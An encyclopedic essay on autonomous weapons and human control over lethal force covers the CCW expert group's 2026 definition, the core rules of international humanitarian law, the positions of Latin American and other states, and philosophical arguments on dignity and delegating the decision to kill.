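# Human control over lethal force and the debate on machines deciding life and death

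## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the question in dispute

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used gun systems of this kind since the early 1980s, mainly against incoming missiles and aircraft. Better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) are now widening the range of targets these weapons can find and attack. Many states, including Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Peru, hold that a machine must never decide whether a person lives or dies. Other governments answer that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs autonomous weapons as it does any weapon, and that human control is only one way of complying with it.

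### How the weapons work

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target and an area to search, and the machine finds the individual target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, defines the profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. For an armoured vehicle, these might be an infrared signature, a speed and a direction of travel. The user therefore does not know which vehicle will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

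The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to the legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), operators send the Harpy into an area they have defined. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a matching source without further confirmation from anyone. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy and more than twenty other countries use, detects, tracks and fires at airborne threats in a similar way. Neither the definition of an autonomous weapon nor the mechanism depends on AI, and the technology can be crude.

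The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while Sari leaves them out because a mine only reacts to whoever steps on it and does not choose among possible targets. Under either definition, a mine kills someone whom no person decided to kill. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the ICRC traces the ban to their indiscriminate effects, so the precedent does not show that the lack of a human decision would have been reason enough for a ban.

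According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms, AI for targeting and loitering munitions for attack. The most cited report of use against people comes from a United Nations panel, which described Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions attacking retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. Sari cautions that the panel's account does not establish that the munitions did all of the target selection on board.

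A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes in a November 2026 explainer that such a drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its human operator. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone also does not become an autonomous weapon just because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

Software that recommends targets also falls outside the definition. The American Project Maven applies computer vision to video and satellite images and marks objects for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly compares telephone, image and location data and suggests targets. These programs have no physical effect of their own. The ICRC does not class a system that sends suggestions to a weapon as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. But how much the human contributes varies widely, and Sari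 observes that some tools may leave the operator with little to do except confirm.

### The Geneva talks and the definition of 2026

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, and the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* stresses that they include all the major military powers. After three rounds of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has worked on the subject since 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of state delegations, which other countries, international organisations and campaigners may also attend, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. From 2024 to 2026 its task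 was to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led the work through successive drafts known as the rolling text. In November 2026, Anews reports, the parties gave the group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing the instrument and to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take.

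The GGE and the CCW both decide by consensus, so one objecting party can stop a text that all the others support. Agreed reports therefore include only what no party was willing to block, and leaving something out is weak evidence that few states wanted it.

In 2024 states had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), according to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of their views. The GGE adopted one on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report. Sari quotes and examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Under this definition, a LAWS consists of at least one weapon and other technical components "operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, "without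 intervention by a human being operating the system".

Before the adoption, the chair explained how he understood these words, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. In his reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. A system also falls outside the paragraph when the people carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation they have identified. If they have only named a category, such as "tanks in this valley", and the system finds the individual tanks, it remains an autonomous weapon.

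Some delegations distrusted that exception. In the United Nations' 31 August transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate called it a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer the weapon is deployed and the farther it travels. Bangladesh's delegate wanted human control to extend to each specific target.

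Sari's doubts concern which components the definition counts as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts spoke of components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which excluded equipment that merely helps. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that "operating together" means the same in plainer words, but Sari is not convinced. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. The arrangement can change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance which combination is the weapon.

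Defining autonomous weapons by capability broadens the definition further. Read literally, it could cover a sensor or a program merely because it could contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon. States might then have to put such equipment through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires for new weapons. Sari calls this breadth unsettled, not a mistake, and expects the argument to return in any later negotiation. The breadth affects what a future rule would cover, but it matters less for the moral dispute, because a munition that searches for members of a category and kills one of them is an autonomous weapon on any of these readings.

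### What the law requires of an attack

Three rules of IHL carry most of the debate.

**Distinction** requires attackers to strike only combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians and anyone who is out of the fight. A soldier with a rifle is a lawful target until he drops it and raises his hands. That change takes a second, and a target profile written beforehand may miss it. The status of some objects can also change. A warship is military by nature, but a house becomes a military objective only in certain circumstances, such as when fighters shoot from it. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are hard, perhaps impossible, to use lawfully against people and against objects whose status depends on circumstances.

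**Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but no formula determines how much harm is excessive. Attacking an enemy ammunition lorry on an empty road raises no difficulty. If the same lorry stops at a crowded petrol station, the commander has to weigh the lives around it against the value of destroying one load, and should probably wait.

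**Precautions** require those who plan an attack to take feasible care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If last week's intelligence listed a warehouse as an arms depot, a commander with a surveillance drone overhead must look again before striking, since displaced families may have moved in. Sari points out that verification comes before proportionality, because there is no lawful attack to weigh until somebody has established that the target is military.

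Autonomous weapons make all three rules harder to apply because the commander does not yet know at launch which object or person the weapon will strike. The ICRC holds that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it is active, and that this is possible only under tight limits on targets, area and duration. Whether anyone can complete those judgments at the moment of launch is contested.

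These duties fall on people, states and other parties to a conflict. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that IHL places no obligations on machines. If a missile hits a school, the people who fired it may have broken the law, but the missile has not, even if it found the school by itself. Delegations can agree on this and still draw opposite conclusions. The ICRC infers that people must make the judgements the duties require. One could equally infer that people are responsible for the outcome but free to choose the means, including a machine that sorts targets better than they can.

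### The question

The sides in this debate agree that nobody may use a weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed this prohibition in resolution 80/57, and the rolling text also contains it. The harder dispute is about weapons that can be used in compliance with IHL.

The question in dispute is whether, even if people could use an autonomous weapon in full compliance with IHL, something would still be wrong or missing because no human decided on each death. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon over a stretch of desert where reconnaissance has found enemy soldiers and nobody else. The weapon detects one of them, who is neither wounded nor surrendering, and kills him. A soldier with a rifle could lawfully have done the same. The commander decided to launch the weapon, but no one ever considered this particular man.

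Human control can be treated as an independent requirement or a derived one. If it is independent, a human must make the decision to kill even where an attack without that decision would comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). If it is derived, human control is required only because, and only to the extent that, IHL cannot be obeyed without it. The December 2025 rolling text treats it as derived, calling for human judgement and control to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law.

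The two positions are easy to confuse because people who hold them use the same words. Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed legal definition, and a state can support it for either reason. At a September 2026 meeting of the committee preparing the CCW's review conference, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate also endorsed human control, describing it as an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose its own forms of it.

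If a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, and fighters from people surrendering, more reliably than any infantryman, someone who wanted human control only to prevent unlawful deaths would have less reason to insist on it, and might even prefer the machine. Someone who thinks that a person is owed a human decision would still have the same reason to insist on human control.

Three answers to the question dominate the debate. The first is yes, on the moral ground that a killing no human decided on wrongs the person killed or degrades those who allow it, even when it breaks no legal rule. The ICRC confines its position paper to IHL, but it likewise treats the ethical concerns as something to address in addition to the law.

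On the second answer, the law already requires human control, so it is a mistake to describe the attack in the desert case as fully compliant. Distinction, proportionality and precautions call for judgements that only people can make, and an attack made without those judgements does not fully comply. The requirement for human control still comes from IHL on this view, but it is permanent, however accurate weapons become.

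The third answer is that the law requires only a result. Attackers must hit lawful targets, avoid excessive harm and take feasible care, and human control is necessary when they could not do these things without it. Türkiye came close to this position on the last day of the GGE, when its delegate said for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On this view, the soldier in the desert was killed lawfully, as soldiers can be in war, and any further objection must rest on something other than IHL.

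## The states that say machines must not decide life and death

Much of the government support for a moral limit on autonomous weapons comes from Latin America. Some of it appears in jointly negotiated texts and some in statements by individual governments. The joint texts are more cautious, so they are weak evidence of what any single signatory thinks about a machine that kills lawfully.

### The Belén Communiqué and the joint replies

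In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states in La Ribera de Belén, near San José, on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. It produced the Belén Communiqué, which Costa Rica attached in full to its reply in the 2024 United Nations compilation of governments' views. The delegates called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to ensure that individuals and states answer for what their weapons do. They asked for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty to secure compliance with international law and with "ethical perspectives".

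They did not write anywhere that a machine may never decide to kill someone. Their worry about dehumanisation could support requiring a human decision for its own sake, but their worry about accountability supports it only as a way to keep someone accountable.

A month later, at a summit in Santo Domingo, the Ibero-American heads of state and government repeated most of the communiqué. They gave more prominence to human rights law, naming it as a guide for new prohibitions and regulations. They also wanted human control to secure victims' human rights and the responsibility of non-state armed groups. Twenty-two states submitted this text to the Secretary-General in May 2024. They included El Salvador, Panama and Peru, but also Cuba and Venezuela, and two NATO members, Spain and Portugal.

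Fourteen states sent a second joint reply. They included all four of the governments named most often in this debate, along with Chile, Colombia, Nigeria, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and others, many of them sponsors of a draft protocol to the CCW. Their argument was mostly legal. They wrote that human judgement and control are essential if the use of autonomous weapons is to comply with international law, and that a human must therefore be able to make "moral and legal judgments about the acceptability of the effects of an attack". The word "moral" goes beyond this argument, since complying with the law would require only the legal judgement. The fourteen also held that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of force, because that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

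### What the four governments have said themselves

Of the four, only Costa Rica also filed a national reply in 2024, and that reply is the plainest statement of the principle: "Delegating life-and-death decisions to autonomous weapons systems is unacceptable". Costa Rica argued that such delegation reduces human beings to data points and contradicts fundamental ethical principles. On 12 May 2025, its ambassador Maritza Chan helped to open two days of UN consultations in New York, where she warned that humanity is at risk "when machines become arbiters of life and death" (Acheson, 2025, *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*). Chan was speaking as chair of the General Assembly's disarmament committee, however, so the written reply is better evidence of national policy.

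El Salvador (2024) used similar words in a national position on military AI dated October 2024. The dangers it said call for regulation or prohibition included giving a machine the power to decide "entre la vida y la muerte de un ser humano" (between the life and death of a human being). The government accepted that AI may help with administrative work and inform military decisions, but said it "must never" ("jamás") replace human decision and reasoning.

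El Salvador includes the life-and-death phrase in a list of risks to human rights and international security, beside biased data and systems that teach themselves. It is therefore unclear whether its condition is as absolute as it sounds, or whether it would still object if those risks disappeared. In the disarmament committee in 2025, El Salvador said it was concerned about weapons without meaningful human control because they could have grave consequences for civilians. It is also less insistent than Costa Rica on an immediate treaty. In its 2024 paper, it favoured starting with norms of responsible behaviour and building binding commitments on them, because technology moves faster than international law.

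Panama's clearest statement came in the last week of the GGE (31 August to 4 September 2026). According to the automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that states must stop "any attempt to cross a dangerous moral red line", and she credited the idea to the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC. She also said that the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and care in attack require "a great deal of human control and reasoning". Human control is also necessary to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime.

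In the same speech, Panama said it preferred the older phrase "human judgement and control" to the chair's new wording, "control and human judgement", but offered to accept the new paragraph for the sake of consensus, together with an amendment from Ireland. Israel welcomed the chair's change because some readers might take the older phrase to mean that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Singapore's delegate objected to a demand in the proposed edits that people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation, saying nobody could do so in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Panama therefore accepted the new word order but backed an amendment that would have restored much of what the old order implied.

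There is less evidence of Peru's position. It filed no national reply in 2024, and neither Peru nor Panama is on the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Peru did put its name to both joint replies. The key phrase it endorsed there, that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", is shared by fourteen governments. The joint replies commit Peru to meaningful human control and to a treaty, but not to the Costa Rican principle that delegating the decision is unacceptable in itself.

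The New York consultations included a session on ethics on 13 May 2025, which might have brought out these differences. Costa Rica, El Salvador, seven other states and the Holy See spoke. But the meeting's official page (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025) has a written statement covering that session from only one government, Austria.

### Why they object

These governments have several reasons for their position, but most would not apply to the soldier in the desert, whom a machine kills lawfully even though no person considered him.

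The moral reason would apply, because Costa Rica's complaint about data points concerns how the machine treats the person it kills, not whether it makes mistakes. Fiji made the same complaint in its own 2024 reply and added that mechanised violence undermines human dignity. Cuba wrote that machines can "in no case" make decisions about human life. Egypt came closest to addressing the desert case directly. It argued that even if programmers could teach an algorithm what is legal under IHL, they could never teach it what is ethical. Egypt was clearly claiming an independent requirement, because it objected even to a machine with perfect legal judgement.

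Egypt made this point less clear by writing, just before it, that delegating the decision to kill is also a grave violation of IHL. If an algorithm could reliably determine what is lawful, it is hard to see why using it would have to violate the law. Egypt may believe that no algorithm ever will, or that the law itself requires a human decision. Either way, Egypt can make its ethical argument without the legal one, and whether the ethical argument succeeds is a philosophical question.

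Other objections concern what machines can do. Costa Rica said that autonomous weapons have a limited ability to make decisions that depend on context "as humans would", and doubted that they are compatible with international law. Panama's remark about human reasoning is similar. In New York, as Acheson reports, Costa Rica also warned that biased algorithms could build human prejudices into the systems that make life-and-death decisions. Malawi feared that machines might kill people on the basis of skin colour, gender or race. These objections are serious, but they would weaken if the weapons got better at judging people, unless the law reserves certain judgements for humans however well a machine performs.

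The most widely shared concern among these states is responsibility. They worry that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, everyone involved can blame someone else or the machine. Fiji explained that this problem might be worse than with other weapons because operators do not directly control when, where and against whom the weapon applies force. Canada's 2024 reply partly answers this concern by stating that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, "whether by a human subordinate or a machine". On that principle, a state could hold the officer who launched the weapon responsible even if no one had decided on each death. Canada did not think this solved the problem, since it also warned that removing people from parts of a weapon's life cycle would make responsibility hard to trace. But better records and clear rules of command would help, and a remedy need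 not include a human decision about every target.

Costa Rica's security argument has even less to do with whether a person or a machine decides to kill. The country fears that criminal groups will use autonomous weapons to protect drug shipments, hold territory and attack police, and that hackers will take over the weapons' targeting. Fiji has similar fears for the Pacific islands. But a cartel's remotely piloted drone would be nearly as alarming, even though a person chooses its targets. The danger is a good reason to control the spread of the technology, and would remain one even if machines made excellent moral decisions.

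Judging by their own texts, Costa Rica, Egypt, Fiji and Cuba claim an independent requirement, although each adds legal or practical reasons. Panama also claims one when it speaks of a moral red line, but the arguments it develops support a derived requirement. El Salvador's text can be read either way. Canada's requirement is an example of a derived one, because Canada wants "an appropriate level of human involvement" so that the weapons comply with IHL. It also believes that armed conflict should remain "fundamentally a human enterprise", a phrase that would suit an independent requirement just as well.

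### Allies and where they differ

The best-known ally of these states is the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In his conclusions to the 2024 report, he described machines with the power and discretion to take human lives as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He repeated this in a message to the New York consultations, according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025). The UN transcript of a September 2025 Security Council debate records him saying that humans "must always retain authority over life and death decisions".

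His proposal for a treaty is less clear. In 2024 he asked for a ban on weapons that function without human control or oversight "and that cannot be used in compliance with" IHL, and for the regulation of all others. Read literally, the ban would not cover a weapon that functioned without human control but could be used lawfully. But in the next sentence Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody must cross, with no exception for lawful targeting. In his 2025 message, he also treated the absence of human control as sufficient grounds for prohibition. That later, simpler statement is probably the better guide to what he wants.

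The Holy See bases its position on human dignity. Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher, in effect the Vatican's foreign minister, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons at the same Security Council debate, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*. A moratorium would halt the weapons at once but leave their permanent status open, whereas Costa Rica wants a treaty to settle it.

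The ICRC makes part of its case in moral terms. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, attended the 2023 conference in Costa Rica and asked whether the world could tolerate "automatic calculations" in place of conscious decisions about human life, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America Warns of the Urgent Need for Autonomous Weapons Legislation* (2023). In New York two years later, she warned of machines that "choose who lives and who dies". Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, also recalled her joint appeal with Guterres in October 2023 for a treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions.

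ICRC lawyers in Geneva ask for less. In the GGE's last week, their delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. A Spanish-language advocacy paper (ICRC, 2026) explains that the aim is to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to prohibit them all. Panama could use the president's red line, but the ICRC's legal argument offers less support for an absolute rule.

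At the same 2023 conference, the Philippines appealed to "the inviolability of the dignity of man", which it presented as a value that Filipinos share with Latin Americans. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact* reproduces the speech. Like Peru, the Philippines also signed the fourteen-state reply, whose reasoning is mainly legal.

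Austria has worked closely with Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 civil society organisations. They held a side event on human rights during the New York consultations, and in announcing it they called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any system that does not allow meaningful human control. Barry (2025), in *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems*, restated the coalition's demand for a treaty that "rejects the automation of killing". In its review of non-governmental submissions to the Secretary-General, the coalition argued that letting a machine decide on life and death denies people the right to be treated as moral agents. Algeria and several other states put more weight on human rights law. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Algeria said that the weapons challenge the right to life because they remove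 human judgement from decisions on lethal force.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not fully satisfy the principle that machines must never decide on life and death. An autonomous weapon that is allowed to attack tanks could kill the crew of a tank that no person selected. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature, but these include warships, which can carry hundreds of people. Fiji wants to prohibit weapons that target people and regulate those that remain under meaningful human control.

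Even Costa Rica would prohibit only those autonomous weapons whose critical functions lack meaningful human control. Its examples of control include adjusting the targets, switching the system off, and restricting its autonomy, area and time of use. A commander in the desert might do all of this and still not know which soldier the weapon was about to kill. Either Costa Rica's idea of control requires more than its examples suggest, or its proposed rule is weaker than the moral principle that machines must not decide life and death.

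### Whether these states give anything up

Neither Costa Rica nor Panama has an army. In the Tico Times report, experts who spoke to the news agency AFP named the United States and Russia as the main developers of autonomous weapons. A sceptic can fairly object that states can easily renounce weapons they were never going to own, and that the burden of a ban would fall on others. China made a related complaint in its 2024 reply, warning that blanket bans or restrictions would undermine states' legitimate defence capabilities.

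Having an interest in a conclusion does not make it false. The objection would also apply to governments that are developing autonomous weapons, which have an obvious interest in finding that existing law is sufficient. And a country without an army is still exposed to other people's weapons. Costa Rica expects traffickers to use them against its police, and it has no military means of answering an attack by a state.

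Countries with substantial armed forces also take this view. Egypt has one of the largest armed forces in the Middle East, and its ethical objection is as strong as that of Costa Rica, which has no army. Colombia, Nigeria and the Philippines, whose armies have fought long internal wars, signed the fourteen-state reply, which calls for rules on developing, possessing and using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Those rules would bind their own forces, so these states would give up at least the future option of using such weapons.

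The armed supporters also have an interest in a ban. Egypt blamed the slow progress in Geneva on states that believe they can keep an absolute advantage in these weapons, and a country without that advantage gains from a ban. The stronger part of the objection is that some supporters have never had to apply the principle to their own defences. Singapore had to ask how a rule on continuous human control would affect a battery with seconds to stop a missile. Costa Rica has no such battery and has not had to choose between the principle and the people the battery protects. Its moral claim may still be right, but its support for a ban is weak evidence of what it would do if it faced that choice.

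## Whether a lawful killing by a machine is still a wrong

Egypt's objection would apply even to a machine with perfect legal judgement, so it needs a moral argument to support it. The most influential one came from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he supposed that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL and would save lives on average. He asked whether letting them decide whom to kill might still be "inherently wrong". He argued that if it is, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

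He meant the question to cover enemy fighters as well as civilians. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a paper in favour of a ban, explains that a campaign based on harm to civilians implies that machines may attack combatants as long as civilians remain unharmed. Anyone who wants human control as an independent requirement therefore has to explain why it is wrong for a machine to kill the soldier in the desert.

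### The premises

Heyns (2017) gave a fuller version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life*. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Before anyone uses lethal force, a person must apply their mind to whether the killing is necessary, and take responsibility for it.
2. This holds in war too, even for people whom the law allows soldiers to kill, because they keep their right to dignity when they lose their protection from attack.
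3. A machine cannot do this thinking, because it does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one.
4. The people who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon cannot do it either, because they act in advance and do not know the circumstances in which the weapon will fire.
5. When such a weapon kills someone, therefore, nobody has made the decision that the killing required, and the killing is wrong even if the target was lawful.

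The philosopher Peter Asaro had defended the first step of this argument in 2012. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey explains that Asaro thought the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation and require combatants to consider the implications of their actions. He concluded that people have a duty not to delegate the power to start lethal force to an unsupervised machine, even one that could comply with IHL. Heyns restates the point by arguing that people have no authority to use force without applying their minds, and so have no such authority to delegate.

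Heyns grants that some people have no regard for life, but thinks that machines lack it by nature. Closer to Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* disputes this, arguing that machines may well be capable of valuing human life, and that people really object to a thing without conscious experience deciding to kill a being that has it. Yet an artillery shell has neither regard for life nor consciousness, and few people object to shells on those grounds. On either account, then, the machine's limitations matter only if it has taken over a decision that a person ought to have made.

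Much therefore depends on the fourth step, which Heyns supports by comparing programming a weapon to passing a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life when it orders the execution of everyone who meets certain criteria, because no judge can then consider the particular case. Developing an autonomous weapon likewise means deciding to kill people "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios". But a judge has the accused in the courtroom and plenty of time, whereas IHL lets a soldier shoot an enemy on sight. Heyns accepts that war differs from a trial because it involves responding to an emergency.

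His position is also less strict than the slogan that machines must never decide. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily for "every individual release of force". He says an operator who picks an area with no civilians has made the decision about distinction and exercised control from the "wider loop". By that standard, the commander in the desert case may have done enough. Asaro's principle, that taking a human life requires an informed and considered human judgement, is harder to satisfy, because nobody made a judgement about the man who died.

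People who believe that a lawful killing by a machine is still a wrong disagree about whom the wrong concerns. Sharkey cites a 2018 report for the Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, that separates arguments about the rights of the person killed from arguments about the duties of the person who kills. Heyns adds that society as a whole suffers a loss, because any chance of mercy disappears. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat the others.

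### The wrong to the victim

Heyns shares Costa Rica's complaint that autonomous weapons reduce people to data. He writes that they literally turn people into the "0's and 1's" of computer code, and make one person's death indistinguishable from that of anyone else who happened to be in range. The victim becomes an object to destroy and has no human being on the other side he could appeal to.

Taken literally, the complaint is too broad, because it also applies to human soldiers. A drone pilot sees the enemy as pixels. A gun crew firing at map coordinates may know nothing about the soldier there, whereas a machine would at least measure his heat and shape. Heyns notes that commanders may also lawfully target people by category, without establishing that any one of them poses an immediate threat. The complaint makes more sense if using the data is harmless in itself and the wrong is that nobody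 considers anything else about the victim. But then someone has to show that enemies owe each other such consideration.

Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him as a subject. On this view, soldiers can respect the people they are trying to kill, partly by recognising that an enemy might have a right not to be attacked, for example because he is not a combatant. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody seems to decide whether he should live or die, so the relationship between attacker and target is missing.

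Sparrow saw a problem with this argument, which treats the robot as the killer when it could equally be a tool. If it is a tool, the relationship is between the officer who releases it and the people she intends to kill, whoever they turn out to be. An officer who launches a cruise missile at distant coordinates is unlikely to know who is there, and a mine kills anyone who triggers it. If those weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon could not be. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, call the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing.

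This reply gives defenders of autonomous weapons only limited support. As Sparrow points out, the more they praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the less plausibly they can call it a tool that carries out an officer's intentions. A critic can also accept the comparison and conclude that killing with cruise missiles and mines is disrespectful too. This position is consistent, but it condemns most long-range weapons, and few of the governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons would give up their artillery.

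A similar difficulty arises at short range. A frightened soldier who shoots at a shape in the dark shows his victim no more respect than a machine would. Unlike the machine, he was capable of respect, but that capacity did nothing for the person he shot because he never used it. If the wrong is that the victim did not receive respect, the soldier's victim and the machine's victim are wronged in the same way.

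Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but people widely regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental. Similarly, if most people think that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for the value of his life, then it does. Sparrow admits that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

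His concession is large because, if the wrong depends on shared attitudes, it could fade as people get used to the weapons. His view also gives a government no independent reason to think those attitudes are correct. But it can explain why autonomous weapons might be wrong when cruise missiles are not, since people may see the two differently.

Much of this debate is framed in terms of dignity, a word some critics think is too vague for the purpose. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) calls it an "essentially open concept" that lets even fierce adversaries voice agreement. To make it more definite, he ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, which Sharkey reproduces, including the rights not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

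Using this list, Birnbacher finds little threat to the dignity of combatants, who know what war involves and may have had the chance to opt out. (Many conscripts have no such chance.) He is more worried about civilians, because autonomous weapons could cause a dread so severe that it violates their dignity, much as torture does. But remote-controlled missiles and drones can cause the same dread.

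Sharkey supports a ban and believes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. But she also finds that other weapons violate it, and that the meaning of dignity varies with culture, period and philosophical position, so she would rely mainly on arguments about what the machines cannot do. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* notes that those who want a prohibition have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity.

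Dignity may be a vague concept, but courts can apply it to hard cases. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. One of its reasons was the dignity of the people on board, even though shooting the plane down might have saved many others. Heyns uses the case because the legislature had decided in advance that a certain category of people could be killed. The ruling gives only limited support to the claim that the soldier in the desert was wronged, because he was a lawful target and the passengers were innocent.

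A different account of dignity applies better to machines. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Pop considered the idea that dignity is a noble rank now extended to everyone. On that view, it might be degrading to be killed by a lesser entity such as a machine. This would distinguish autonomous weapons from a soldier's rifle, but only if the machine, rather than the officer, does the killing, and that same assumption caused problems for Nagel's argument. The victim is therefore wronged only in Sparrow's conventional sense, and only as long as people hold the attitudes behind that convention.

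### The fault in delegating

Asaro's duty to deliberate falls on the person who uses force, so that person can breach it even if the victim would notice no difference. Similarly, a doctor who switched off a patient's life support after tossing a coin would be acting badly even if a proper review would have led to the same decision.

Heyns argued that the dignity of people on the side that deploys the weapon is also at stake. They are moral agents because they make choices and answer for the results, and they give up some of that agency if they let machines kill in their name. In his 2013 United Nations report, he wrote that a human being must "internalize" the loss of each life, and he warned of a vacuum of moral responsibility. This would be a problem even if lawyers found someone to hold liable for the machine's errors, because it also arises when the machine makes no error. The Strategy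 Bridge essay *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues in Kantian terms that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat people.

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz connect autonomous weapons with systematic killing. They write that people increasingly present such killing as a desirable outcome in war, although it has long been associated with some of history's darkest episodes. Their concern usefully challenges the common assumption that removing anger and fear from killing can only improve it.

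The frightened soldier is less of a problem here. If he fires without thinking, he fails in his duty, though others may excuse him because he was terrified. His failure does not entitle a government, which has years to prepare, to arrange killings that nobody will think about.

Artillery is the harder comparison. An officer who orders a barrage considers a place, a time and the sort of people likely to be there, but not each person. If the duty requires a judgement about every person killed, she breaches it, and so does almost everyone who uses a long-range weapon. A state that intends to keep its artillery could not accept that result, although a pacifist could. If the duty only requires serious thought about the attack, both she and the commander in the desert can fulfil it.

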